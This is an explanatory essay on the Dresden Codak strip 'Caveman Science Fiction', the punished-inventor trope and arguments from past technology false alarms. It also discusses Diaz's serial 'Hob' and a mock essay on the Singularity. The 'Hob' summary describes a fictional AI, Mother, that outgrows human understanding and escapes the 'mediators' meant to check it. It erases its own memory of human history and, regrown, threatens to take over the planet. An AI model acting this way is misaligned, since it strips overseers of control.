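# "Caveman Science Fiction": Dresden Codak's parody of technophobia and its use in arguments about AI

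## What happens in "Caveman Science Fiction", and what is it making fun of?

"Caveman Science Fiction" is a one-page comic strip from 2009 in which cavemen tell pessimistic science fiction stories about their own inventions. It is part of Dresden Codak, an American webcomic by Senna Diaz, who was then working as Aaron Diaz. In the stories, inventions such as fire turn out badly, and a caveman repents with a line that readers immediately began quoting: "Me go too far! Me am play gods!"

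The webcomic was four years old by then. It began on 8 June 2005, according to *Dresden Codak* on Fanlore, a fan-written encyclopedia. The name plays on the Dresden Codex, a Maya book, and Diaz has called the comic a "celebration of science, death and human folly". Its usual heroine is a scientist, Kimiko Ross, whose acquaintances include a very small Carl Jung. TV Tropes, a reader-written catalogue of storytelling conventions, describes a typical joke in which the characters play a fantasy game called Dungeons & Discourse. One of them is a "Dark Kantian", compelled to do evil regardless of its utility. In a 2008 interview, CBR's *"Dresden Codak" Digs Deep Into Life & Death*, Diaz reported knowing physics and the history of science best, and described writing single strips with a stack of books and Wikipedia within reach. That year the comic won Web Cartoonists' Choice Awards for its use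 of colour and of the medium.

Readers new to Dresden Codak can follow "Caveman Science Fiction" without knowing any of this. *The Archives* on Diaz's site lists it among the short standalone comics, with the description "cavemen with big imaginations".

### The cavemen's stories

Diaz put the strip online in 2009, probably on 22 September, and blogs were passing it around by the first days of October. It is a set of miniature stories. One concerns fire and another the digging of latrines, and neither, according to Gizmodo's *If Cavemen Wrote Pessimistic Science Fiction, We'd Never Get Anywhere*, goes "terribly well". (A hammer sometimes turns up in descriptions of the strip. The early notices don't mention one.)

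The latrine story seems to be about where the pit leads. In the MetaFilter discussion thread *Me Go Too Far! Me Am Play Gods!* (2009), one reader picked out the line "Hole must end somewhere!" to use as an automatic e-mail reply. On the Straight Dope message board, somebody compared the last episode to a half-remembered short story in which people dump rubbish into a wormhole, a tunnel between distant parts of space. The aliens at the far end throw their own rubbish back, and that is how the two species meet. The comparison fits a latrine better than a fire, so the page probably ends with the latrine story, and with consequences coming up out of a very deep pit.

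The speaker of the famous line says "me", so the line is a confession by the person who went too far. It is almost a word-for-word translation of something scientists in films say when their experiments end in disaster. Diaz has put it into the broken English of film cavemen and made God plural, as a Stone Age speaker presumably would.

These are film cavemen in other ways too. Diaz included a dinosaur, which delighted a MetaFilter reader who knew that dinosaurs and cavemen never met. *The Ascent of Caveman* (Zorich, 2007) traces that pairing on screen to D. W. Griffith's *Man's Genesis* of 1912, and remarks that cavemen have since become a convenient device for making statements about human nature "and selling car insurance". Similar material appeared earlier in newspapers and magazines. According to The Ullage Group's *Moses Battles the Pterodactyls (6)* (2009), an 1894 cartoon that many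 historians count as the first newspaper comic strip was already a joke about evolution, and the popular picture of early man often owed little to Darwin or the Bible. The caveman is a stock figure that cartoonists use to talk about the present, and Diaz could count on readers to know this without explanation.

### How the joke works

Diaz keeps the plot and solemnity of an ordinary film about a scientist who goes too far, and changes only the invention. In such a film, the scientist makes a discovery, somebody has misgivings, the discovery gets loose, people suffer, and a survivor draws the moral at the end.

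That one change lets the audience judge the invention for themselves instead of relying on the storyteller. Nobody owns a teleporter, so a film about one can make it as lethal as the plot requires, and the audience has no experience to check the film's opinion against. Readers of the strip have eaten cooked food and used a toilet that day, so they have already made up their minds about both inventions, and Diaz never has to argue that fire was worth it. The strip is funny because the cavemen don't know what readers know about these inventions.

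In the stories, the pessimists are right, and fire does bring ruin on whoever tamed it. The words "science fiction" in the title present these disasters as something a caveman made up, so the reader laughs at what this imaginary author dreamed up. Without those words, the page would be a comic about some unlucky people and a dangerous discovery. Diaz had used a related trick in *A Thinking Ape's Critique of Trans-Simianism*, a mock essay in which an ape dismisses as laughable the idea that a tool could ever make another tool.

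The talk of offended gods is sillier when it is about a latrine than when it is about fire, because a latrine has no grand mythology and hardly anyone now thinks of it as technology.

In a joke from *The Simpsons* that TV Tropes also records, a mob riots against science and attacks the natural history museum. The bartender Moe smashes a mammoth skeleton, it falls on his back, and he cries out that he can only hope medical science will cure him. Moe both hates science and depends on it, so the contradiction is visible on screen. The cavemen in Diaz's strip don't contradict themselves, but the reader depends on the thing they fear. A reader who has ever agreed with a film about meddling scientists may feel slightly caught out.

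Many readers draw an argument from the joke: people would have been wrong to fear fire, so we may be wrong to fear whatever we fear now. The joke would be just as funny if that argument were bad.

### The punished inventor

Diaz is copying what could be called the punished-inventor plot, in which someone makes something new, others accuse the maker of playing God, and the new thing ruins its maker. TV Tropes describes a common film version under the heading "Science Is Bad". Research goes wrong and produces a monster or a catastrophe. The lead scientist refuses to believe that the work is flawed, or doesn't care who gets hurt. The heroes try to stop it, the creation kills the scientist, and the heroes turn out to be right. According to the entry, a story qualifies when it puts the blame on having meddled with forbidden things in the first place, and a mad scientist or a dangerous machine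 isn't enough.

In *Mimic* (1997), a very clear case, scientists breed a mutant cockroach to stop an epidemic that is killing children, and it works. Years later the cockroaches have grown to six feet and eat people, and characters keep saying, more or less, that the scientists trespassed on God's territory. The film doesn't make clear what the scientists should have done about the dying children. In *Deep Blue Sea* (1999), a researcher enlarges the brains of sharks to harvest a protein against degenerative brain disease. The sharks become clever and kill nearly everybody, and neither of the two survivors is a scientist.

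*Prey 2017 Part 11* (Young, 2021), an essay on a video game, cites Diaz's strip as a parody of this type of story and uses *Jurassic Park* (1993) as an example of the type. Young suggests that a sensible moral for the film would be that people shouldn't revive extinct predators and exhibit them to thousands of civilians. Instead, a character keeps insisting that there are things people shouldn't touch and weren't meant to know. Unlike a warning about one park, this comes close to technophobia, a fear or dislike of new technology as such, whatever the evidence about a particular device. A caveman could object to fire in the same words.

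Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is the usual first example of this plot, but it fits less well than its reputation suggests. Victor Frankenstein brings a creature to life, is horrified by how it looks and runs from the room. The creature is gentle at first and learns to speak by watching a family through a chink in a wall. It begins to kill only after people, including that family, have driven it away, and the killing gets worse when Victor destroys the companion he had promised to make for it. Judging by these events, Victor's great fault is deserting the creature. There is also some support for the reading that he was wrong to make it at all. In her introduction to the 1831 edition, Shelley writes of the frightful effect of any human attempt to mock the Creator's mechanism, and the dying Victor advises a friend to avoid ambition, though he immediately half withdraws the advice by saying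 that somebody else may succeed.

In James Whale's 1931 film, the blame falls on the creature's creation rather than its mistreatment. The film opens with a man stepping through a curtain to warn the audience about a scientist who tried to create a man "without reckoning upon God". Frankenstein's assistant, sent to steal a healthy brain, drops it and brings back a criminal's, so something is wrong with the creature before anyone mistreats it. When the experiment succeeds, Frankenstein shouts that now he knows what it feels like to be God. The comic's "Me am play gods" is more or less a caveman version of that line.

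Shelley subtitled her book *The Modern Prometheus*, after the Greek myth in which Prometheus steals fire from the gods and gives it to human beings. Zeus has him chained to a rock, where an eagle eats his liver. *Anti-technological sf* (2007), a blog post that complained about the genre's hostility to technology two years before Diaz's strip, traces science fiction about the dangers of science to *Frankenstein*, "or arguably Prometheus". If that is right, Diaz's fire episode is less far-fetched than it looks, since people in antiquity did tell a story in which the bringer of fire is punished. But the cavemen object to fire itself, whereas Prometheus's offense was stealing from Zeus. The Greeks who told the story kept using fire, and Prometheus boasts of it as a gift to mortals in the play *Prometheus Bound*.

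### Which stories are the target?

The Straight Dope discussion began as a game, with a bonus for guessing which classic works Diaz had in mind. Other readers soon doubted that he had specific works in mind. One thought the strip used stock science fiction themes. Another thought it was really aimed at films, because written science fiction is generally more optimistic about applied science, while films express the fear that "Man Will Go Too Far".

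That seems right about the famous line, which is much closer to Whale than to Shelley, but it may be too easy on the books. *Anti-technological sf* discusses stories in general, including those in the pulp magazines, which often showed some belief that the human soul was superior to cold machinery. The wormhole tale that the latrine brought to mind was also a short story. So the plot appears in print too, though films have made it familiar to people who have never opened a science fiction magazine.

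Its popularity comes partly from the needs of storytelling rather than anyone's opinion of technology. Young points out that a story needs trouble, and that "scientists invent something and everything is fine" is a dull story. If the audience has come for the science, the simplest choice is to let the science cause the trouble. David Cronenberg, who remade *The Fly* in 1986, has given much the same reason for the bad ends scientists meet in his films. He adds that real people, from the Curies to the Challenger astronauts, have risked or lost their lives in the pursuit of knowledge. Young thinks one such story does no harm, but a whole culture's worth of them starts to feel like hostility to science, even if no single writer meant it. TV Tropes unkindly sums up the resulting message as "everything we have so far is good, but we should stop now." Diaz's strip presents nearly the same message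 in a Stone Age setting.

### The first readers

Weird Things' *what if cavemen had science fiction?*, posted on 4 October 2009, treats the strip as something close to a tribute. In its reading, Diaz moved the common threads of Golden Age science fiction, the magazine fiction of the mid-twentieth century, back to prehistory. The post concedes that the result is not very optimistic, but says a story has to have a twist. Most of the post defends science fiction as a genre that puts present worries into a new setting, has inspired generations of scientists and engineers, and gets too little respect from critics.

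Gizmodo's short post, which credits Reddit for the find, took the opposite view, that Diaz was mocking science fiction that shows technology in a bad light. In the headline, Gizmodo added its own claim that with such stories "we'd never get anywhere". The joke relies on the reader knowing that fire and latrines caught on despite any objections people may have had at the time, and it gives no reason to think that a gloomy story could have stopped them.

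The MetaFilter thread of 5 October is the liveliest record of how readers reacted. Within twenty-five minutes of the first post, a reader had added an episode about a stick for throwing a sharp stick farther, the most important advance in stick technology "since losing eye", so the pattern was evidently easy to pick up. Many of the other comments expressed relief. Diaz had spent 2007 and 2008 on "Hob", a long serial about transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to exceed present human limits, and several people in the thread had found it confusing or tiresome. One of the most popular comments said it was disappointing to learn that Diaz was a transhumanist at all. The strip therefore pleased an audience that was far from convinced by its author's hopes for technology.

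A reader called wobh thought "Caveman Science Fiction" was more successful than all of "Hob" as science fiction, and even as transhumanism, while also being "a keen-edged satire of it all". The reader did not elaborate, but the comic can be both science fiction and satire if Weird Things was right that good science fiction puts a present worry in a new setting, since Diaz moved one to a cave.

The title later became a label. Young's essay on the 2017 video game *Prey* praises the game under the heading "This is NOT Caveman Science Fiction". In the game, researchers on a space station study dangerous aliens and extract from them a way of copying skills from one brain to another. Nearly everyone dies, yet no character ever suggests that studying the aliens was wrong in itself. Young blames the man in charge, who hid the danger from his staff, so that nobody had a plan when the aliens got out.

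## Is the strip a good argument against technology panics?

Young was writing about a video game, and most others who have cited the strip were also discussing fiction. Aside from AI, there are very few documented cases of anyone using it to argue about a real technology. No well-known debate about genetic engineering, nuclear power or life extension relies on it.

The simplest uses of the strip are wiki entries that classify stories. On its Dresden Codak page, TV Tropes lists the strip under "Science Is Bad", as a parody that takes the idea to extremes. Tropedia, a similar reader-written wiki, includes it in an entry on that kind of plot, with the words "Brutally satirized in this Dresden Codak strip". Neither wiki uses the strip to answer an opponent. But the Tropedia entry also discusses real life, and its warning there applies to anyone tempted to use the strip against a critic. According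 to the entry, people who object to one application of a technology are often labelled "anti-science", sometimes by mistake and sometimes because somebody wants to discredit them.

Vaccines came up once, in the MetaFilter thread of October 2009. A reader posted "ME AM HYGIENE", which sounds like a line from the latrine story, and added that at least Diaz wasn't one of "those horrid anti-vaxxers". The comment was a joke about Diaz, not an argument for vaccination, and nobody replied to it.

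Diaz's earlier mock essay, in which an ape dismisses the idea of a tool that makes tools, did become part of a real argument. MetaFilter's *A satirical rendering of Transhumanism* (2008) reproduces a letter from someone who had received the essay from Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for life extension who wanted critics of transhumanism to reply to it. The letter's writer passed the request on to the members of a seminar, saying that the essay was apparently becoming "canonic" among transhumanists and that no critic had answered it, apparently because none had taken it seriously. The caveman strip has no comparable history on record, so there is little reason to credit it with changing anyone's mind about a technology. But plenty of people who have never seen the comic make the same argument that readers draw from it.

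### The argument from past false alarms

Written out in full, the argument from past false alarms goes like this:

1. People have raised alarms about many new technologies.
2. Most of those alarms turned out to be false.
3. Today's alarm about some technology belongs in the same reference class, the set of past cases with which it is fair to compare it.
4. So today's alarm is probably false.

There is nothing wrong with the argument's form. Someone who has heard a neighbour's car alarm go off forty times with no thief can reasonably ignore it the forty-first time. But premise 2 needs a count, and premise 3 needs a similarity between the old alarms and the new one that bears on whether the new one is true. Diaz, who was writing a joke, gives a few episodes but no count, and leaves the reader to supply the similarity.

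Many everyday uses of the argument get the likeness wrong. *Why don't you go live in a cave?*, an essay unrelated to Diaz, objects to the retort in its title, which critics of technology seem to hear often. It calls the retort's imagined target the "anti-technology caveman", a straw man who rejects all tools. Diaz's cavemen are close to that, since they oppose fire itself. Someone who wants lead taken out of petrol but is happy to drive is making a different kind of claim, and the failure of the cavemen's fears is no guide to it. The essay goes too far when it treats any mention of the cave as a sign of bad faith. Some people who mention it sincerely believe premises 1 to 3, and they deserve an answer.

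Readers can also draw weaker conclusions from the strip than the one in line 4. The most modest is that people's fear of a device proves nothing about whether it is dangerous. One case of people fearing something harmless is enough to establish this. The point is useful to remember during a scare, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the scare is justified. It also becomes false if "fear" includes the worries of people who have examined what they fear, because an engineer's alarm about a bridge is some evidence that the bridge is unsafe.

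The strip also supports a more modest conclusion, that stories are not evidence. A film-maker decides whether the sharks get out, so the audience learns nothing about shark research from their escape. This seems to me the point the strip establishes best, because a reader who laughs at the cavemen has noticed an author rigging the outcome.

But the same rule applies to Diaz. Nobody knows whether any Stone Age person objected to fire. *Raging Against the Machine*, an episode of the history podcast Historical Blindness, suggests that early humans must have feared fire at first, but adds that we can't know for certain. Diaz invented the cavemen's alarm, so it can't count as a past false alarm.

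That leaves the strong reading, that fear of a new technology is usually wrong. *Avoiding Irrelevance*, a paper about technophobia among psychologists, makes nearly the same claim. According to its abstract, history has repeatedly shown that once a technology is in mass use, "early concerns are shown to be overinflated and then inaccurate". This is a historical claim, and a comic can't show whether it is true.

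### The record of alarms

Novels are a good case for the strong reading. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, finds the same widespread worry about novels, then radios, then smartphones. Hardly anyone now shares the fear some people had in the eighteenth century, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Technology in Context*, that "reading addiction" would lead the young to act out the risky behaviour in books such as *Gulliver's Travels*.

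Orben mainly criticises the response to these panics, which wastes a great deal of money and effort. Researchers lack a theory for applying what they learned about the last technology to the next, so they start again each time, and public concern moves on before the evidence has resolved it. If that is right, many panics ended because people got used to the technology and began worrying about something else, not because anyone showed that the worry was baseless. Orben's history is therefore strong evidence that technology panics recur, but rather weaker evidence that they are false.

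Calestous Juma's *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016) covers several centuries of resistance to new products, and margarine is one of its best examples. American dairy interests attacked it as unwholesome counterfeit butter. Congress put a special tax on it in 1886, and a few states required sellers to dye it pink. Juma argues that people resist new things mostly because of what they expect to lose, and the dairy farmers correctly expected to lose customers. Fear of the unknown had little to do with it. Whether the health scare was a false alarm is harder to judge. It looks like one until the twentieth century, when manufacturers filled margarine with partly hydrogenated oils, whose trans fats turned out to be bad for the heart, though the dairy lobby of 1886 hadn't predicted that.

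The alarm over genetic engineering was much closer to the language of the strip. Khan (2008) takes the title *then your eyes shall be opened, and ye shall be as gods* from the serpent in Genesis, and quotes the biochemist Erwin Chargaff, who called the new techniques "an irreversible attack on the biosphere". The quotation comes from a post by the science writer Carl Zimmer about the disaster that never came. By 1982 engineered bacteria were making insulin for diabetics.

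But biologists took precautions. They paused some of the experiments in 1974, and at a conference at Asilomar in California the next year they agreed to contain the riskier ones, partly by using bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. Regulators relaxed the rules later, when the hazard began to look small. Chargaff's alarm was probably false, but nobody knows what would have happened if biologists had ignored it completely.

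Some famous false alarms about technology were actually complaints about bad books. The podcast Historical Blindness examines quotations often used to show that earlier generations feared books, and finds them cherry-picked or cut short. Edgar Allan Poe called the multiplication of books a great evil because the useless ones made it harder to find correct information. Benjamin Disraeli supposedly called printing the greatest misfortune that ever befell man, but the line comes from a character in one of his novels who is complaining that nine-tenths of books are nonsense, so it is even weaker evidence than the podcast suggests.

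The podcast is less convincing on Socrates, who appears in nearly every such list for having said that writing would weaken the memory. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, he does tell a story in which an Egyptian king warns that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories, though Socrates saw no disgrace in writing itself. The king may well have been right, and writing was still worth adopting.

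The same episode describes a crowd in revolutionary Paris that destroyed an early telegraph because people suspected it was being used to signal to royalists in prison. The Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1817, had worked with similar machines all their lives. They were protesting against the loss of their work and of control over their hours, and they understood both losses very well. Anyone who calls their protest a false alarm is judging that the later gains to everyone else matter more than those losses. That judgment may be defensible, but it doesn't show that the Luddites were mistaken.

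Some alarms were true. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. Britain introduced rules about the dust in 1931 and banned the last kind of asbestos in 1999. Because the diseases take decades to appear, asbestos still kills about 5,000 people a year there.

Leaded petrol followed a similar course. In 1924, workers making the additive, tetraethyl lead, began to hallucinate, and several died. At a conference the following year, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would poison the public too gradually for anyone to notice in time. Frank Howard, speaking for the manufacturer, called the additive an apparent gift of God, so here the religious language came from the inventor's side. An official committee found no good grounds for a ban. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for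 cars, stopped in 2021.

Neither these two terrible examples nor novels and margarine show how often alarms are true. The nearest thing to a count is *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), by Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner. They searched the literature and interviewed experts for alleged cases of regulators acting against minor or nonexistent dangers. They found 88, but after examining each one they accepted only four: saccharin, food irradiation, the American swine flu scare of 1976 and a disease of maize. The European Environment Agency used this result in the second volume of its *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013) to answer the complaint that precaution leads to endless false alarms.

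Only some of the other 84 alarms were real risks. In others the science was still unsettled, or the authorities had never regulated the thing, so it couldn't count as a case of needless regulation. Two of the four accepted cases aren't about technologies. The sample also came from lists of supposed false alarms about health and the environment, and it included no panics about novels or radio. Hansen and colleagues showed that people who complain about false alarms have been careless in choosing their examples. That damages premise 2, which usually rests on such a list, but it doesn't give the true proportion of false alarms, and as far as I can tell nobody has a good estimate of it.

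### Choosing fire and latrines

Diaz's examples have the same defect, but more severely. The joke depends on readers knowing better than the cavemen, so Diaz could only use inventions that turned out well. Choosing cases this way guarantees that the fears look foolish. The same joke would fail with a Roman architect warning that lead pipes make water unwholesome, because the architect Vitruvius did write that, and he was right.

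The problem extends well beyond comics. When an alarm proves true and people act on it, the technology tends to disappear from daily life. Few people today have heard of the X-ray machines that shoe shops once used to check the fit of children's shoes, while fire and toilets are still part of daily life. People looking for examples of once-feared technologies will therefore mostly find ones that survived. The claim in the abstract of *Avoiding Irrelevance* has the same bias, because it covers only technologies that reach mass adoption. Even among those, leaded petrol and asbestos are exceptions to the claim, and they were in mass use for decades.

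A successful warning can also look like a false one afterwards. If engineers add a safety valve because someone predicted explosions, and none happen, that person seems to have worried needlessly.

Fire and latrines were also more dangerous than the joke requires. Fire burns down houses, and a latrine dug too close to a well contaminates the drinking water. A caveman who warned of these dangers would have been giving good advice. The cavemen in the strip are ridiculous because they blame the invention itself and draw no lesson about where to dig. So the strip is an argument against technophobia, but a very weak one against a warning that names a particular harm and a way to avoid it.

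### What if most alarms really are false?

Even if the count came out as the strong reading requires, it wouldn't necessarily follow that people should ignore alarms, because ignoring a true alarm can do much more harm than heeding a false one. Suppose that 5 out of 100 alarms about new technologies are true. Heeding any alarm, true or false, does 1 unit of harm but prevents any harm from the technology. Ignoring a false alarm does no harm, and ignoring a true one does 50 units.

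A society that heeds every alarm loses 100 × 1 = 100. A society that ignores them all loses 5 × 50 = 250, two and a half times as much, even though it is right 95 times out of 100. Ignoring every alarm becomes the better policy when the harm from an ignored true alarm falls below 20, because 5 × 20 = 100. In general, an alarm is worth heeding when its chance of being true, multiplied by the harm of ignoring it if it is true, is greater than the loss from heeding it.

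Diaz's choice of fire has some force because it shows how much people can lose by heeding an alarm. One unit might be a fair estimate of the loss from a ventilation rule or a year's delay. Giving up fire would have deprived people of cooked food, warmth, and every later invention that needed a furnace. In the example, if heeding an alarm loses more than 2.5 units on average, ignoring them all becomes the better policy. People who quote "Me go too far!" at a cautious opponent may have this in mind, and they have a point when the proposal really is to abandon something as useful as fire.

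A society doesn't have to treat all hundred alarms alike. If an inquiry took 0.2 units and always identified the true alarms, a society could investigate every alarm and heed the true ones using 25 units in total, 20 for the inquiries and 5 for the response. Real inquiries are less reliable, and Orben complains that research on novels, radio and their successors has mostly failed to produce an answer before people stopped asking.

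## What do Diaz's other works say about minds greater than ours?

Before "Caveman Science Fiction", Diaz wrote "Hob", a serial that ran in Dresden Codak from 2007 until 22 October 2008. It is about the Singularity, a supposed future point at which machine or enhanced intelligence makes change too fast for people to follow. In the story, the Singularity happens and goes badly for nearly everyone. During the same period, Diaz wrote *A Thinking Ape's Critique of Trans-Simianism*, which draws its humor from an ape who wrongly argues that nothing like the Singularity could ever happen.

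### The plot of "Hob"

Kimiko Ross runs a shop that sells nostalgia. Her machine briefly revives customers' old memories, and she uses those memories as raw material for an artificial intelligence without telling the customers. Then she finds a huge robot that has no memories. She names it Hob and decides it would make a good body for her AI.

In a note to Dresden Codak's *Hob #16* (2008), Diaz explains that such a robot might work like "utility fog", a swarm of hypothetical microscopic robots that link arms. They would be almost invisible with their arms stretched out and would form a hard solid with them pulled in. Hob consists of trillions of molecular robots like these and has no central processor. Its memories are repeated throughout its body, so it would still function if someone cut it down almost to a molecule. In January 2008, Diaz thought people might have utility fog in "20 or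 30 years".

Hob comes from after the Singularity, and a group of time travellers wants it. They tell Kimiko that an AI called Mother cared for people in their era, and that it had become so advanced that nobody could understand it or much wanted to. According to TV Tropes, Mother gave people everything they asked for. They grew childish and irrelevant, and nearly died out because they preferred virtual worlds to having children. Some people merged with machines to become "mediators", who were supposed to keep Mother in check but failed. Humans eventually won a war against Mother, but the victory blinded them all, and Mother wiped its own memory, which held most of human history.

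Kimiko works out from this history that the technology people saved from Mother eventually grows back into Mother, and that the travellers mean to destroy the robot before it takes over the planet. She won't help them. She thinks Hob could transform civilisation within a decade, and she calls the threat of global extinction "piddling by comparison". When her friend Dmitri Tokamak warns that she is going to wipe out the human race, she answers, "Good! All they ever do is die!" and then breaks down in tears. Her own mother died when Kimiko was a child, and Diaz presents her hatred of humanity largely as grief.

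The travellers aren't reliable either. Some of them keep Kimiko talking while others go after the robot, and they turn out to be planning to settle on the Earth of her time. TV Tropes also gives a worse motive for the war than the one they offer Kimiko, saying they wrecked their own Earth because they felt technology had taken the meaning out of their lives. Late in the story, their leader hears Kimiko's name and recognises it as the name Mother had before the world changed.

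### Who is to blame?

Mother is a machine that does what people ask, without malice. The harm comes from what they ask for and from their giving up on understanding it. Diaz said much the same to CBR in September 2008, a few weeks before the serial ended. He said the story showed "the future I'm afraid of", in which people live for consumption and their own base desires while machines live their lives for them. Its central idea, he said, was "human beings inventing themselves out of existence".

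Talking Comic Books' *Webcomic Spotlight* nevertheless praises "Hob" for a "remarkably positive outlook" on the Singularity. The review says Diaz looks at both sides and finally concentrates on the benefits of technology. This is hard to reconcile with the interview, or with a future in which everybody goes blind. It is more plausible if the reviewer was thinking of Kimiko. Robots attack her near the end, and she loses both legs, her left arm, her left eye and part of her spine. She designs mechanical replacements and keeps improving them in later comics, and TV Tropes describes her as no less human for it.

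"Hob" resembles the stories that Diaz parodied a year later only in its bare plot. A brilliant scientist ignores a warning, risks everyone's life for a discovery and suffers terrible injuries. Gizmodo's *The misanthropic cyborg girl to lead you through the Singularity* describes her as eager to use the robot "even at the risk of global destruction". But the people who warn her destroyed a planet themselves, and she recovers with more technology, whereas a character in *Deep Blue Sea* would have given up the research.

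In "Hob", Diaz tells a story in which an invention ruins the world, so the caveman strip shouldn't be read as a rejection of all such stories. "Hob" attributes the disaster to people handing their lives over to something they had stopped trying to understand, while the cavemen give no comparable explanation of what could go wrong with fire.

The serial ends with a joke at the expense of transhumanism. At the beginning, Kimiko sees a handsome man in a café with a book by the transhumanist philosopher FM-2030, and daydreams about the conversation they could have. At the end she finally asks him out for coffee, and it turns out he thinks it would be cool to have a big robot body for "sportball".

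### The axolotl

Diaz told CBR that the central idea of "Hob" came from a passage about the axolotl in Richard Dawkins's *The Ancestor's Tale*. The axolotl is a salamander that normally stays in its juvenile form all its life, keeping its gills, living in water and breeding without ever growing up. Given the right hormone, though, it can turn into an adult that lives on land. Diaz called this a metaphor for the future of humanity, which suggests that people may be the juvenile form of something nobody has yet seen.

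The zoologist Julian Huxley became famous in 1920 for making axolotls metamorphose by feeding them thyroid gland. In a note to Dresden Codak's *Hob #4* (2007), Diaz calls Huxley a pioneer of neoteny, the keeping of juvenile features in adult life, says he coined the word "transhumanism" in 1957, and playfully asks whether the two facts are related. (Huxley had used the word a few years earlier, and he wasn't the first.) The episode takes its title from a novel by Huxley's brother Aldous, in which an English earl finds a way to live for two centuries but matures into an ape.

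The metaphor is comforting in one way, because an axolotl is still alive after it changes into a land salamander, and so is Kimiko after she gets her new limbs. The apes in Diaz's essay don't go through such a change.

### Thog's case against Dr Klomp

The essay was online by 18 September 2007, when a blogger called Peter linked to it in *Trans-Simianism* (2007) as "an amusing parody" and filed it under humour and artificial intelligence. Diaz may have published it earlier. It purports to be a translation of a cave painting more than 300,000 years old by Thog, a *Homo erectus* and Professor of Finding an Animal and then Killing It. Thog attacks Dr Klomp, who forecasts a "Quickening", when culture will begin to change much faster than biology.

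Klomp is plainly a version of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The title of Klomp's latest cave painting, *The Quickening is Near*, echoes Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil says he expects that by 2045 people will be able to multiply their intelligence "many millions fold". Klomp thinks one post-simian might out-think all the world's apes combined.

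Thog's first complaint is about Klomp's reliance on Morg's Law, which says that a sharp rock can chisel a sharper one, so hand-axes get exponentially sharper. Morg's Law stands for Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Thog admits that Morg's Law has held so far, but says a rock can only get so sharp and the improvement is already slowing. Critics of Kurzweil argued the same way. The physicist Theodore Modis, for example, wrote in 2006 that growth which looks exponential usually turns out to be the early part of a curve that flattens. Kurzweil answered that when one technology reaches its limit, another takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. Klomp likewise says that somebody will find new materials, and Thog asks what these "miracle rocks" are. They turned out to be ores, which people learned to smelt into metal.

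Thog also accuses Klomp of choosing his examples to fit. Fire and the hand-axe took more than a million years and the bow only 2,000, but that doesn't show that the next invention will come sooner still. This is a sound point about method. Thog is less careful a few lines later, when he calls it absurd that a tool could make another tool, even though he has just accepted a law about rocks that sharpen rocks.

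Klomp also expects apes to write their thoughts on flattened tree bark once they have solved the problem of making words visible, which he considers an engineering issue. Thog replies, in writing on a wall, that words are sounds, not pictures, and that no amount of wishing will change this. His objection corresponds to the real claim that a mind is the wrong sort of thing to exist in a computer. The philosopher John Searle argued that a program only manipulates symbols, and that manipulating symbols isn't understanding. Thog's dislike of keeping his memories on "cold, lifeless bark" is also a fair imitation of how many people feel about uploading a mind to a machine.

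Thog is right that words are sounds, but written marks can stand for those sounds. Klomp also goes too far when he says that memories will "literally become immortal", since a written memory outlives its owner without keeping the owner alive. Someone who hopes to survive by uploading needs much more than Klomp's bark could provide, so the success of writing is poor evidence that uploading would work.

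Then Thog asks what a post-ape could think of that an ape can't. He says apes can already tell one another where they are, where to eat and sleep, and where to shelter from the rain, and he asks how fast a brain has to be for that. People who doubt that superhuman intelligence would amount to much sometimes argue the same way, by listing what they already use their minds for. The joke works because readers can think of algebra and Thog can't. He can't discover what he is missing, and if minds greater than ours are possible, we would be in the same position.

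Thog's last objections are about whether the new world would be worth having. He complains that the bow has "desimianized" hunting, which used to offer the pure experience of clubbing an animal to death with a rock. Inkstain's *On a Post-Simian Future* (2007) quotes this passage and Thog's dread of a time when drinking water flows to an ape's feet. When Klomp promises that "hygiene" will let apes live into their late twenties or thirties, Thog asks what they would do with all that time. He fears a "cold, passionless race" that has lost both ape emotions, fear and not fear.

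These have real counterparts too. Bill McKibben argued in *Enough* (2003) that genetic enhancement would take the meaning out of achievements such as running a marathon, and Thog asks when apes will decide that "enough is enough". An anonymous copy from 2010, collected in Know Your Meme's *The Singularity*, uses those words as its title, though Diaz may not have chosen it. The bioethicist Leon Kass wondered in 2001 whether tennis professionals would enjoy playing a quarter more tennis. Reason's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About Transhumanism and the Singularity* describes the usual picture of transhumanism as people with giant heads in a "sterile, passionless future".

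Thog's fear of comfort is awkwardly close to Diaz's own. When Diaz ridiculed an ape for thinking that ease would rob apes of their nature, "Hob" was already running, and in that story ease nearly wipes out the human race. The two works may still be consistent, because Klomp values the bow for giving apes more time to think, whereas Mother's people have plenty of time but have stopped thinking. If that is the difference, Diaz objects to what people do with comfort rather than to comfort itself.

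### What happened to the apes

Klomp was right about nearly everything, including writing, new materials and longer lives. He was also right about the forecast that Thog finds most shocking, that apes would have "little or no place" in the world to come. *Homo erectus* died out before any of its members could enjoy running water. The last known ones lived in Java a little over 100,000 years ago. Nobody knows exactly why the species died out, though some early populations were probably our ancestors.

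The essay is therefore a good joke about people who think radical change can't happen, but it gives no reason to think such change is good for those it overtakes. This is an interpretation, since Diaz isn't known to have explained the essay this way, but it relies only on Klomp's predictions and the later fate of Thog's species. Readers find the outcome delightful because they are the post-simians, whereas Thog would have had to judge it as one of the apes. His foolish arguments about rocks and bark don't show that he was wrong to object.

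When Aubrey de Grey sent the essay round as a challenge to critics of transhumanism, one of them could have asked where Thog is now. De Grey could have answered that he wanted to lengthen the lives of people already living, which is closer to the axolotl than to the ape. That answer doesn't apply to a forecast in which some other kind of being takes over.

The essay also doesn't support forecasts that the change is close. By Diaz's dating, Klomp's announcement that the Quickening was near came about 295,000 years before the invention of writing. The dates shouldn't be taken too literally, since they come from a joke that gives *Homo erectus* bows and arrows. Still, they imply that for more than ten thousand generations, an ape could have ignored Klomp and kept hunting without missing anything.

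### Diaz's stated views

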